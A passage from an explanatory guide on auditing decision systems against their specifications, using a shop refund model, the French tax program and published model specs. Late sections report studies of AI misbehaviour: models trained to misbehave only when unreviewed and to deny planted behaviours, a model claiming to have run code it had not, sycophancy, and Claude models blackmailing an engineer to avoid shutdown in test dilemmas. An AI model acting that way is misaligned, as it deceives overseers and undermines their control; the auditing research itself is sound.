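The 45-day rule and the policy differ on all 120 requests, or 1.20%. The model differs from the policy on 1.02% and from the rule on 0.18%. The gap between 1.20% and 1.02% is 0.18 percentage points, the most the inequality allows. An analyst who knew only how often the rule differs from the policy and from the model could be certain that the model breaks the policy, in somewhere between 1.02% and 1.38% of cases. If the analyst had instead recovered "30 days for everyone", which is the policy itself, the rule would differ from the model on 1.02% of requests, which is exactly the violation rate.

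Someone can also choose a high-fidelity summary to make a system look better than it is. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues produced rule lists that closely matched unfair models but looked considerably fairer.

### What a percentage is worth

A fidelity figure needs a baseline. If 9,000 of the 10,000 requests qualify under the written policy, the model approves those and the 102 exceptions, so a rule that approves everything has a fidelity of 91.02% and is wrong only on the 898 refusals. The written policy is wrong on 102 decisions, 89% fewer than this baseline, and the 45-day rule is wrong on 18, 98% fewer. These reductions show the difference between the two rules more clearly than their fidelities of 98.98% and 99.82%.

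The test cases may also contain no example of a rare clause. Suppose a clause applies to one request in 10,000. The probability that a log of 10,000 random requests contains no such request is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. The analyst would need about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing the clause applied at least once, and could easily dismiss a single odd decision as an error.

Even perfect agreement on the test cases leaves some doubt. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 medical paper's warning that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero. If the rule and the model disagree on a share p of all cases, the probability of finding no disagreement in n random cases is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n cases without a disagreement, the analyst can say with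 95% confidence that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that did not occur in a trial.

| Random cases without a disagreement | Upper bound on the disagreement rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

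The written policy gets 1.02% of refund requests wrong, so an analyst who tests it on 100 random requests has a 36% chance of finding no disagreement. The upper bound on the error rate after a perfect score is 3%, which is still above the policy's actual rate. The table also shows why *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of how to certify the risk of AI agents, notes that demonstrating very small failure rates by testing takes very many trials.

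An analyst who finds disagreements needs to allow for chance when reporting them. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, counts a promised limit as kept if the whole 95% confidence interval lies at or below it, broken if the whole interval lies above it, and undetermined otherwise. Suppose the shop will accept a rule that disagrees with the model on at most 1% of requests, and treats its 10,000 decisions as a random sample. The interval for the 45-day rule runs from about 0.1% to 0.3%, so the rule keeps the limit. The interval for the written policy runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%, so the result is undetermined, even though the policy's 98.98% agreement rounds to the required 99%.

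### Held-out cases and subgroups

The easiest check is to apply the rule to held-out cases, and it can come before checks that need specially built requests. A case stops being held out once the analyst has changed the rule because of it. If the records allow, the held-out cases should also be more recent than the others, because the shop wants to know whether the rule holds for next month's customers.

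The analyst should then report the result separately for each branch of the rule and for each group of people whom an error could affect differently. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) tested a language model that simulates survey respondents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the simulator scored 0.85 for the whole sample but 0.40 for conservatives. The overall score does not show this gap, though the subgroups were small and the paper calls such gaps only suggestive.

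Random samples contain few members of a small group. Of 1,000 random refund requests, only about 12 would fall under the exception. If the recovered rule matched the model on all 12, its error rate in that group could still be as high as 22%. The rule of three, which is less accurate for small samples, gives 25%. The analyst can instead build 300 requests that fall under the exception and submit them all.

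These extra requests must not distort the overall error rate. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) handles a similar problem by weighting each test case by how common it is in real use compared with the test. This works only if the tester knows both frequencies. At the shop, the exception covers 1.2% of real requests, so a 15% error rate within it adds 0.18 percentage points (1.2% × 15%) to the overall error rate, however many of these requests the analyst submitted.

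### Matched pairs

A recovered rule can predict held-out cases well without showing which attributes the model relies on, as *Surrogate Fidelity* and the two equally accurate lists of principles illustrate. A matched pair, two inputs that differ in only one attribute, directly tests whether the model relies on that attribute.

At the shop, the analyst takes a request for $80 on day 40 and submits it once with twelve years' standing and once with two, keeping the customer number and everything else the same. The analyst then submits a second pair with the same standing but different customer numbers. The analyst repeats both comparisons on a few hundred requests of different kinds and counts how often the decision changes, and in which direction. If the decision changes only with the customer number, a rule about ten years' standing is wrong.

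A pair of cases can also show that a plausible explanation doesn't match the model's behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a dilemma in which doing nothing kills four men and swerving kills four women. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, chose to do nothing and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid taking action. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. The rule "do nothing if the numbers are equal" would have predicted the first answer but not the second. Such cases were a minority, with about 7% of frontier models' explanations leading every predictor in the study to a wrong forecast.

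Matched pairs can miss an attribute's effect when another attribute can produce the same decision. Suppose the model approves a late return if the customer has either been with the company for ten years or has a low customer number. For a customer who meets both conditions, changing only one doesn't change the decision, so neither appears to matter.

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested ways to find the words that trigger a rule in decision models, the type that includes LAYA and JEV. Delaunay planted a rule in the instructions, such as treating any medical note with the word "saffron" as an emergency. When one word triggered the rule, removing one word at a time found it almost every time. When either of two words was enough, only 64% of the words this method ranked highest were real triggers. Two methods that compute Shapley values,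 which measure a word's average effect across many combinations of the other words, stayed at 97% or more but needed hundreds of queries per note.

An analyst who suspects that two attributes interact can measure the interaction with four queries. The analyst submits the request with both attributes, with each one alone, and with neither. The interaction is the approval probability with both, minus the two probabilities with each alone, plus the probability with neither.

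| Request on day 40 | Approval probability if either attribute is enough | Approval probability if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attribute | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Long standing only | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Low customer number only | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Result of the calculation | −0.88 | +0.90 |

A negative result means the attributes can replace each other, and a positive result means they work together. In Delaunay's tests, the sign was right in at least 98% of cases.

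An analyst who can change the model's internal states can run a stricter version of the same test. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) accepts a rule only if the rule still matches the model after an intervention that preserves only the components it names.

### Cases near thresholds

Most refund requests are not close to a limit, so a rule with a slightly wrong limit can pass all the tests so far. For each number in the rule, the analyst should submit requests just below it, exactly at it and just above it, while keeping them well inside the other limits. For the ten-year condition, this means submitting an $80 return on day 40 for people who have been customers for eight, nine, ten, eleven and twelve years.

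A model's limit may be gradual even if the old program's was sharp. If the approval probability climbs from 0.1 at eight years to 0.9 at twelve, "at least ten years" is a simplification, and the analyst should report the probabilities too. The model's limit may also be slightly higher or lower than the rule states. If all 18 refusals among the 120 requests went to customers with less than eleven years' standing, changing "ten" to "eleven" would raise the rule's fidelity from 99.82% to 100%.

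For images and text, the nearest cases are those that resemble the rule's category but don't belong to it. *AtomEx* (2026) presents short scorecards that imitate an image classifier. In a typical run, the scorecard for beagles wrongly accepted 41 test images, 34 of them from closely related classes. The paper claims only that a scorecard matches the classifier in distinguishing a class from images in general, because the scorecard accepts many images from neighbouring classes that the classifier rejects.

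Delaunay found a similar weakness in the models themselves. When the trigger word was "velvet", the models usually ignored words of similar meaning, which was correct. But when a note contained a longer word containing it, such as "velvetwood", they decided correctly only 28% to 31% of the time. An analyst who tested only notes with and without "velvet" would have recovered the rule in the instructions, not the one the models applied.

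### Repeated sampling

The 18 refusals can have two causes, which look the same in the log. The model may always refuse those 18 requests because of some condition that the rule lacks, such as the eleven-year limit. Or it may approve each request under the exception with a probability of 85%, in which case the 18 customers were refused by chance.

Resubmitting each of the 18 refused requests three times shows whether the rule is missing a condition or the model's decisions are partly random. If each submission has an 85% chance of approval, a given customer would be refused all three times only 0.3% of the time. If the refusals persist, the analyst should look for the missing condition. If most of them turn into approvals, no rule that gives a fixed answer can be right about more than 85% of this group on average, and the rule should be written as "approve with a probability of about 85%".

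The size of the test matters more when the behaviour is rare. If a model wrongly approves a refund once in 1,000 attempts, a test of 300 attempts has a 26% chance of catching it, but a shop that handles 10,000 requests a day would wrongly approve about ten a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that the probability of an unwanted answer differs between inputs, and that much of the risk often comes from the few inputs with the highest probabilities. They measured those probabilities on a small set of inputs and extrapolated to predict the highest probability in a larger set. When they used 900 harmful requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts this rough are not accurate enough to estimate a refund budget, but they can help a tester decide whether a larger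 test is worthwhile.

Some systems don't need repeated sampling. The decision models that Delaunay ran on a single computer gave identical outputs for identical requests. The analyst can confirm this with a few dozen repeats and use the remaining queries on new cases.

### New kinds of input

All these tests use inputs that somebody thought of. A model may behave differently when a customer writes in Portuguese, attaches a photo or asks for an exchange instead of a refund, and the rule may not cover these cases. The analyst should try such inputs and record which kinds of input the tests covered.

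Li and colleagues estimate how much remains undiscovered by extending the Good–Turing method, which biologists use to judge how many species they have yet to see. The basic method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases. For example, an analyst might run 2,000 test requests, sort the disagreements between the rule and the model into kinds, and find three kinds that occurred only once. The chance that the next request reveals a new kind is then about 3/2,000, or 0.15%.

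A tester who checks such an estimate after every case and stops when it looks good will sometimes stop too early by chance. Li and colleagues' version gives an upper bound that remains valid whenever the tester stops, but it can require many cases. They tried it on records of AI agents writing software, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the bound on the chance of a new kind of failure below 10%. A refund model probably has far fewer ways to disagree with a rule, so its bound should fall faster. The bound covers only the mix of inputs the tester sampled or can correct for, so it would not account for a later change such as customers starting to send photos.

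Some behaviours appear only in contexts that nobody would think to test. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained small models to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. One model, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. The researchers tried ten kinds of prompting attack, with 100 answers each, and could not distinguish these models from normal ones.

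Kane and colleagues could detect hidden behaviours by training models on examples that openly showed the suspected behaviour, while allowing only a small share of the adjustable parameters to change. Models that already had the hidden behaviour learned to show it faster than models that did not. The method also worked on an open model, Qwen3.6, which an earlier search had caught claiming to have run code that it had not run. When training could change only 5% of the parameters, this behaviour reached 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced, while two behaviours that the search had not found stayed at zero. To use this method, an analyst must already suspect a particular behaviour and be able to train a copy of the model. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

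### After every update

A test result applies only to the version of the system that the analyst tested, so after each update the analyst should resubmit a fixed set of requests that includes matched pairs, cases near every limit and a random sample of ordinary traffic. The analyst has to compare the decisions request by request, because equal numbers of new approvals and new refusals leave the approval rate unchanged. If 300 random requests all get the same decision as before, the share of changed decisions in ordinary traffic is below 1% with about 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

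Updates to the surrounding software can also change a system's decisions. Delaunay ran the decision models on Ollama, a program for running open models locally. With one version, asking a small model two questions in the same request changed many of its yes-or-no answers, but the effect disappeared with a later version. The same update changed the formula for the "confidence" figure reported with each decision. For one set of probabilities, the old formula gives 0.632 and the new one gives 0.844. If the shop sent every decision with a confidence below 0.7 to a clerk, the clerk would no longer see such cases after the update, even though the model hadn't changed.

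Test requests should also have the same form as real ones. Even with the newer version, adding a second question changed 15% of one larger model's choices between options. If the shop's software sends questions about the refund and the customer's mood together, an analyst who sends only the refund question may be testing a different system.

### Learning from counterexamples

Under certain conditions, an analyst can recover a rule exactly and know that it is exact. Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987) gave a procedure, now called L*, for learning a finite automaton, a machine that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the sequence according to its final state. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* describe the two kinds of question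 the learner may ask a teacher. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the target accepts a particular sequence. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete automaton and asks whether it is right. If it isn't, the teacher returns a counterexample, which is a sequence the automaton classifies wrongly.

Suppose the shop's model also flags customers whose last two visits were both returns. With P for a purchase and R for a return, the procedure goes like this:

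1. The learner asks about a customer with no visits, then about P and R. The model flags none of them, and the simplest automaton that fits has one state and never flags anyone.
2. The learner presents this automaton. The teacher rejects it and gives RR as a counterexample.
3. The learner looks for histories that get the same answer now but different answers later. Neither P nor R leads to a flag, but adding another R does so only after R. P and R must therefore lead to different states, and RR to a third.
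4. A few more membership queries show where each further visit leads. The new automaton has one state for no recent return, one for a single return and one for two or more in a row. The teacher accepts it, and the learner is finished.

The number of steps grows only moderately with the number of states, so the procedure is practical for quite large automata. Without step 2, the learner could have kept the rule "never flag anyone", which had agreed with every answer up to that point. Infinitely many automata will fit the answers, no matter how many membership queries the learner asks.

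The analyst can answer membership queries by running the model, but nobody can answer the equivalence query. That would require already knowing whether the rule matches the model on every possible input, which is what the analyst is trying to find out. The procedure also assumes that the target is a finite automaton and always gives the same output for the same input. A language model may not meet either assumption.

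In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used a trained network as the teacher and approximated the equivalence query. They compared each proposed automaton with a simplified, finite-state version of the network. When the two disagreed on a sequence, they queried the network to find out which was right. Even when the two agree, the automaton may still be wrong. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applied the approach to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and called equivalence queries "generally intractable". *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Large Language Models* (2023) used the same two kinds of query to learn if-then rules from language models.

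An analyst with only query access can replace the teacher with random tests. The analyst tries each proposed rule on random inputs, treats any disagreement as a counterexample, revises the rule and tests again on new inputs. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares equivalence queries with this kind of approximate learning. Each attempt is another chance for a bad rule to pass by luck, so the tests have to get longer. To keep the total risk of accepting a bad rule at 5%, the analyst can allow 2.5% for the first rule, 1.25% for the second, and so on. Accepting a rule as at least 99% faithful then takes 369 cases without a disagreement for the first rule, 438 for the second and 993 for the tenth.

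Random cases often miss rare counterexamples, so the analyst should also test cases where the rule and the model are likely to disagree, such as requests near a limit and requests where two candidate rules give different answers.

### Planting a rule to test the method

These tests check a single rule. To test a recovery method, researchers plant a rule in a model and see whether the method finds it, as in the audit of stroke models. Several such tests exist for language models. In an early one, Marks and colleagues (2025) had four human teams investigate a model trained to have a hidden objective, and three of them found it.

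People can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI investigator instead, along with 56 test models. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

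The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which has another model write many text openings for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that read internal states helped with some models but did less well overall.

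How the model was trained mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned it from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. The shop's model learned its exception from past decisions, which are more like conversations than documents, so the lower figure may be the better guide. Behaviour limited to one group of people was also hard to find by chance. The investigator rarely discovered the special treatment of Anthropic staff through ordinary chat, but found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on some models with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation.

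A guess succeeds in this benchmark if it names the behaviour, which is a much lower standard than stating a rule with its limits. "It favours loyal customers" would probably count as a correct guess about the shop's model, but it wouldn't predict what happens on day 46. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge in ordinary training. The models also had quirks that weren't planted, so a "wrong" guess may describe a real behaviour.

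A planted-rule test also fails if the model doesn't follow the planted rule. Two of the seven models in Delaunay's study often didn't follow their rules, and one of them almost never did. A method that reported no rule in that model would have been right. Delaunay therefore explained only decisions in which the model had followed the rule. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, likewise confirmed that their models used a secret fact before testing whether an auditor could extract it. Kane and colleagues used only the AuditBench models that clearly showed their planted behaviour.

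The shop can run a small version of this test on its own analysts. Someone outside the team trains copies of the refund model with one extra exception each, such as ten more days for goods bought in December, and uses a few hundred queries to check that each copy applies its exception. The analysts receive these copies mixed with unaltered ones and have to state every exception and its limits. The unaltered copies show how often the analysts report an exception that isn't there. If the analysts find the planted exceptions in all of ten altered copies, the shop can be 95% confident only that their method finds at least 74% of exceptions like these.

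## Comparing recovered rules with the intended specification

Once a recovered rule matches the system closely, the analyst can compare it with what the organisation wants. The comparison has four steps.

1. Put the specification in a form that decides cases. The shop's policy becomes a function that takes a refund request and returns "approve", "refuse" or "the text leaves this open".
2. List the differences. The analyst applies the recovered rule and this function to the same requests and groups the requests on which they differ by the condition responsible.
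3. Confirm each difference by submitting such requests to the system itself.
4. Sort the confirmed differences by cause.

The first step takes more judgment than it seems. The shop's policy leaves open whether the $500 limit includes delivery and whether an online purchase happens when the customer orders or when the shop takes the payment. An analyst who picks an answer just to complete the function adds a rule to the policy, and may later mistake the system's departures from that rule for policy violations. This is why the function needs its third answer. Someone who hasn't seen the system's decisions should write the function, because it is easy to interpret a vague sentence to match them.

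The function itself can be wrong, so it needs a test. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) describes a way to evaluate formal specifications that software generates from plain-language statements. The method compares each specification with the original statement, a reference version and any labelled examples. It also distinguishes checks that failed from checks that could not run. The shop can run a similar test by having a manager decide thirty requests by hand from the written policy, then checking that the function gives the same decisions.

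In the second step, the 45-day exception accounts for 150 of the 1,200 evenly spread requests, but all 150 reflect one difference with one cause. The analyst should also compare the function with the system's own decisions, in case the recovered rule is wrong. In the third step, one $80 return on day 40 from a customer of twelve years confirms the exception in the old program. With a model, the analyst may need to submit the request repeatedly, each time through the whole deployed system.

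### Five causes of a mismatch

| Cause | What has happened | Evidence for it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery error | The system doesn't do what the recovered rule states. | The difference disappears when the analyst submits the cases. | The analyst |
| Ambiguous specification | The text allows both decisions, contradicts itself or leaves the case out. | Careful readers who haven't seen the system's decisions disagree. | Whoever issued the text, or a court if the text is law |
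| Outdated document | A later decision, which is on record, has replaced the text. | A dated memo, a contract or a change in the law | The owner of the document, who has to update it |
| Legitimate but undocumented policy | Someone with authority adopted the rule, but nobody added it to the text. | That person confirms it, or a change request names who approved it. | The manager responsible for the policy |
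| System defect | The system departs from a clear text that the organisation still wants. | Nobody approved the departure, or the approval has expired. | The same manager, while engineers choose the repair |

It makes sense to start with the causes that are easiest to check. A few queries will reveal a recovery error, and asking two colleagues to read the text will often reveal an ambiguity. The other three causes can produce exactly the same behaviour, so further queries won't separate them. To do that, the analyst needs to know when the rule entered the system, who asked for it, and whether that person had the authority to do so. Consistent application of the rule doesn't show that it was intended, because a system can apply a bug just as consistently.

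Dates are useful, but it is easy to read too much into them. If the shop reissued its policy after the exception entered the program and still printed "30 days", the managers may have rejected the exception or may never have heard of it. A colleague's explanation of why the rule makes sense is even weaker evidence, unless the colleague was there when somebody adopted the rule.

Engineers often decide whether the exception is a defect or legitimate without noticing, by deleting it because it contradicts the policy or by editing the policy to match the program. That decision belongs to the manager responsible for refunds, who must also stay within the law. If consumer law gives online customers two weeks to cancel an order, the shop can offer them more time but not less.

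### Sorting the 45-day exception

In the old program, the slice and a test run rule out a recovery error. The policy states the 30 days clearly, so ambiguity is not the cause, and nobody has found a later decision that would make the document outdated. The remaining explanations are an undocumented policy and a defect, and the code is consistent with both.

The program's version history might give the date of the change, and the marketing department might have kept its old leaflets. If a leaflet from the same month advertised the 45 days for long-standing customers only until the end of January, the exception has been a defect since that February. If a retired manager remembers ordering it as a permanent benefit, it is an undocumented policy. If the analyst finds neither, they should record the cause as unresolved and ask the current manager what the rule should be now. Adopting the exception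 would make it policy only from today and wouldn't show who authorised the refunds of the past ten years, which an auditor may still want to know.

Training a model on the program's past decisions doesn't change this answer. The model applies the exception because the program did, so the model's behaviour is no further evidence that anybody wanted the exception. The managers who approved the training didn't know about it, so the shop can hardly have adopted it by choosing the archive as training data.

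The model creates a new mismatch wherever it copies the exception incorrectly. In the earlier example, it approved 102 of the 120 requests that the exception covers and refused 18. The 18 refusals are errors if the exception is policy; otherwise, the 102 approvals are. The manager therefore has to settle whether the exception is policy before anyone can count the model's errors. If the refusals turn out to follow an eleven-year limit instead of the ten-year one, that limit can't be an undocumented policy, because nobody chose it.

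An archive that included clerks' overrides would complicate the comparison further. A clerk may be authorised to do a regular customer a favour, but a model trained on many such favours may grant them to everyone who resembles those customers, which is a rule nobody authorised.

### The French income-tax program

The French tax code is much longer than the shop's one-sentence policy, at roughly 3,500 pages. The tax authority, the DGFiP, applies the code's income-tax provisions with a program it has maintained since 1990. In *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020) describe how they recovered what this program does. The program's rules fill about 92,000 lines in M, a language the authority designed for the purpose. The authority had published most of these lines after requests under a law similar to the US Freedom of Information Act, but nobody outside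 the authority knew exactly what M's statements meant.

Blank boxes on the tax form show the difficulty. M gives a blank box the value "undefined", which is different from zero. Suppose a rule gives households with more than two children a larger tax break and all others the minimum. If the rule tests the number of children directly, a household that left the box blank gets an undefined tax break, not the minimum. The authority's programmers avoided this by writing "+ 0" after the variable, which turns a blank into a zero but looks pointless to a reader who doesn't know why it is there.

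The researchers took more than a year to work out M's meaning. At first they invented households, typed them by hand into the authority's public tax simulator, and adjusted their account of M until it gave the same results. This gave them enough credibility that the authority let them into its offices. They could read the source code of its compiler there, the program that translates M into executable code, provided they took no information away.

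Reading the code revealed details that testing had missed. To round a positive amount, M adds 0.50005 and drops the decimals, whereas ordinary rounding adds 0.5. An amount of 10.49996 therefore becomes 11 instead of 10. If the decimals are evenly spread, this affects about one amount in 20,000, so a person typing in test households would almost never see it. During the visit, the researchers also gained access to the logic of 35,000 unpublished lines of C code, which run the M rules several times with different inputs. The authority had withheld these lines because it feared that someone might exploit security flaws.

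The researchers then wrote their own compiler, Mlang. It matched the authority's results on all 476 usable cases from the authority's test suite, and the old system's results on 1,267 random variations of those cases. A search program then generated more varied households, which reached parts of the calculation that no official test had covered and exposed a few bugs in Mlang.

Even as evidence of fidelity, 100% agreement has limits. The authority's lawyers write the 476 cases by hand, the cases cover a limited variety of households, and the researchers never received the tests for tax adjusted after an audit. Even if the cases had been a random sample of tax returns, the rule of three would still allow disagreement on up to about 0.6% of returns.

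The result also doesn't show whether the program follows the law. If a programmer had misread an article in 1998 and entered a tax credit of 20% where the law grants 25%, Mlang would also calculate 20% and pass the tests. MLanguage's *The Mlang compiler* explains that passing means only that Mlang reproduces the authority's computation. The lawyers who write the test cases presumably notice some such errors, but a few hundred households can't cover the whole tax code.

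Checking the program against the law would require matching its lines of code to articles of law, but M's programmers left few clues for doing so. *Catala* (2022), a paper about a newer language for legal rules, reproduces an expression from the published M code and says that only the person who wrote it could know which article it models.

Catala avoids the problem by starting from the legal text and placing the code beside it. *Catala* (2021) formalises French family benefits this way in about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. A comparison with OpenFisca, an existing model of French taxes and benefits, revealed a discrepancy over the income cap. The comparison could only show that the two programs differed. The correct rule was in Article L755-12 of the Social Security Code, under which the cap does not apply to families with one child in overseas territories.

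Merigoux and colleagues expected Mlang to process all French tax returns within a few years. By September 2022, Mlang had passed the tax authority's private tests for incomes from 2018 to 2021. Its developers archived their public repository on 30 January 2026. According to code.gouv.fr, a French government catalogue of public code, the tax authority has kept a copy in its own account since about then and was still updating it in the spring. The authority therefore seems to have taken over maintenance, but this doesn't prove that it uses Mlang to calculate actual tax bills.

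Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) mentions completed proofs of concept for Catala with the tax authority and the national family benefits fund. For its Catala version of income tax, the DGFiP keeps a list of open issues with labels that separate legal decisions from programming. An issue can be labelled "interpretation required" or "not validated", and it becomes "validated" only when the authority has approved the legal reading. "Implemented" is a separate label. A shop could use the same system for its list of mismatches, so that no programmer changes a rule before the responsible manager has decided what it should be.

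### Whether long-standing behaviour should count as the specification

The French researchers treated the old program as the standard because they wanted to replace it without changing anyone's tax. Some would go further and argue that a rule a system has applied for decades is the specification, even if it contradicts the documents.

One argument for this view is that documents are incomplete. A written policy rarely covers how to round a fraction of a cent or what a blank field means, but a running system has to handle both. A second argument is that people rely on what the system does. Merigoux and colleagues note that the tax authority's results are legally binding, unlike those of a Python version of the tax and benefit system built by another government agency. Customers may also have planned around a refund period that they have always had. Finally, an old system makes a replacement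 easier to test, because a team can automatically compare the two systems' answers for every test case, while someone has to interpret a text before it yields any answers.

The main objection to treating a system's behaviour as its specification is that the system would then conform by definition, so nothing it did could count as a defect. If the 45-day exception survives only because a programmer forgot to switch it off, this view also gives that oversight the same authority as a manager's decision. The objection is stronger for public bodies, because a tax office can't change the law by miscalculating. A taxpayer who loses money through an error can challenge the result, however long the error has been in the program.

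A system's behaviour also includes regularities that nobody intended, such as a decision model's sensitivity to the order in which options are presented, and these can persist for years.

Contract law faces a similar problem when the code of a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, differs from its readable summary. In *Programming Languages and Law*, Grimmelmann (2022) calls deciding what happens then one of the field's "most vexing problems" and suggests writing the terms once and generating both the code and the summary from them. This can prevent new mismatches, but it doesn't help with a system whose code and documents already differ.

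The arguments for long-standing behaviour are good reasons to treat it as evidence of what the organisation wants and to leave it in place until someone with authority decides, but they don't justify skipping that decision. The evidence is strongest where the text doesn't cover the case and the people responsible have known about the behaviour and accepted it, as may be true of the tax program's rounding. It is weak for the 45-day exception, because the policy is clear and no manager knew about the exception. The shop may still owe its long-standing customers some notice before it removes the extra days.

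The case for favouring behaviour over the specification is even weaker for trained models. A new version may behave differently from the last one, so people may have no stable practice to rely on.

### Published specifications for language models

Some developers of language models have published documents describing the behaviour they intend, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. An auditor can therefore start from these documents, but they consist of broad statements, such as "be rationally optimistic", that aren't enough on their own to decide particular cases.

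*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turned such statements into tests. A language model invented situations in which a statement matters, such as a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement, and wrote prompts for them. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, collected replies from 16 models, and had models judge whether each reply complied. The main test was whether a developer's model satisfies the developer's own document when that model is also the judge. The average was 81.6% for Anthropic, 75.9% for OpenAI and 64% for Google.

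These figures aren't a fair ranking of the developers. The requirements differ between documents, and the one used for Google was a list of rules for Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot. The Gemini models may never have been trained to follow those rules. The researchers also picked prompts that would produce a mix of good and bad replies, so failure rates in ordinary use are probably different. All the models are now old, and the Anthropic document was the 2023 version of its constitution.

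The individual mismatches are more informative, and they have different causes. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the Model Spec. OpenAI attributed this to how it had weighted feedback in training, so the defect was in the system. In the case of first aid, the Model Spec included instructions to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the Spec's wording, since CPR would prevent harm. An auditor who looked only at the low scores would have blamed the models.

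A company's specification applies only to its own systems. Claude and Gemini models broke OpenAI's rule that a refusal should normally take one sentence, but Anthropic and Google never promised to follow it.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for faults in the specification text itself. They had language models write more than 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving honest business advice. They then measured how far the answers of twelve models differed. Five of the twelve were OpenAI models, which should all follow the Model Spec. Three judge models assessed by majority vote whether these five models' replies complied with it. In the table, which is based on 1,000 requests of each kind, a reply fails if the judges found it non-compliant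 or ambiguous.

| Requests | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Strong disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most useful for finding faults in the specification. If five models give very different answers and the specification is sound, at least one answer should comply. When all of them fail, there may be no compliant answer. Zhang and colleagues found such conflicts, where refusing could violate the instruction to assume that users have good intentions and helping could violate the restrictions on dangerous information.

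A case is harder to classify when all the models fail in the same way. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the Model Spec they should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues see a conflict between that instruction and the document's requirement of factual accuracy. Training may also have made the models too cautious, or OpenAI may want the refusal but not have written it down. Only OpenAI can determine which explanation is correct.

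Disagreement among the judges added further uncertainty. On 5,000 replies, Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1%, OpenAI's o3 in 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5%. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. Claude objected to the reply for omitting these topics, while o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false, and both positions are defensible.

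The choice of judge and voting rule can change the result. On the requests that divided the OpenAI models most, all five failed 9.7% of the time when judged by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time when one judge's objection was enough to fail a reply. A conformance rate for a text of this kind therefore means little unless the auditor names the judge and the voting rule. When judges disagree, the auditor should send the case to whoever wrote the text, because a sentence in it may need an example or a clearer definition.

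### Checking a repair

A developer who decides that a mismatch is a defect can train the model on cases like the ones it failed. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this repair at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Earlier tests had put Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses that avoided the misbehaviour. This reduced misbehaviour on the original tests only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also included reasoning about the ethics of the situation, it fell to about 3%.

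Yet training on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model had improved mainly on the kind of case it was trained on. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of fix risky because it removes the visible symptom and makes the remaining problem harder to detect.

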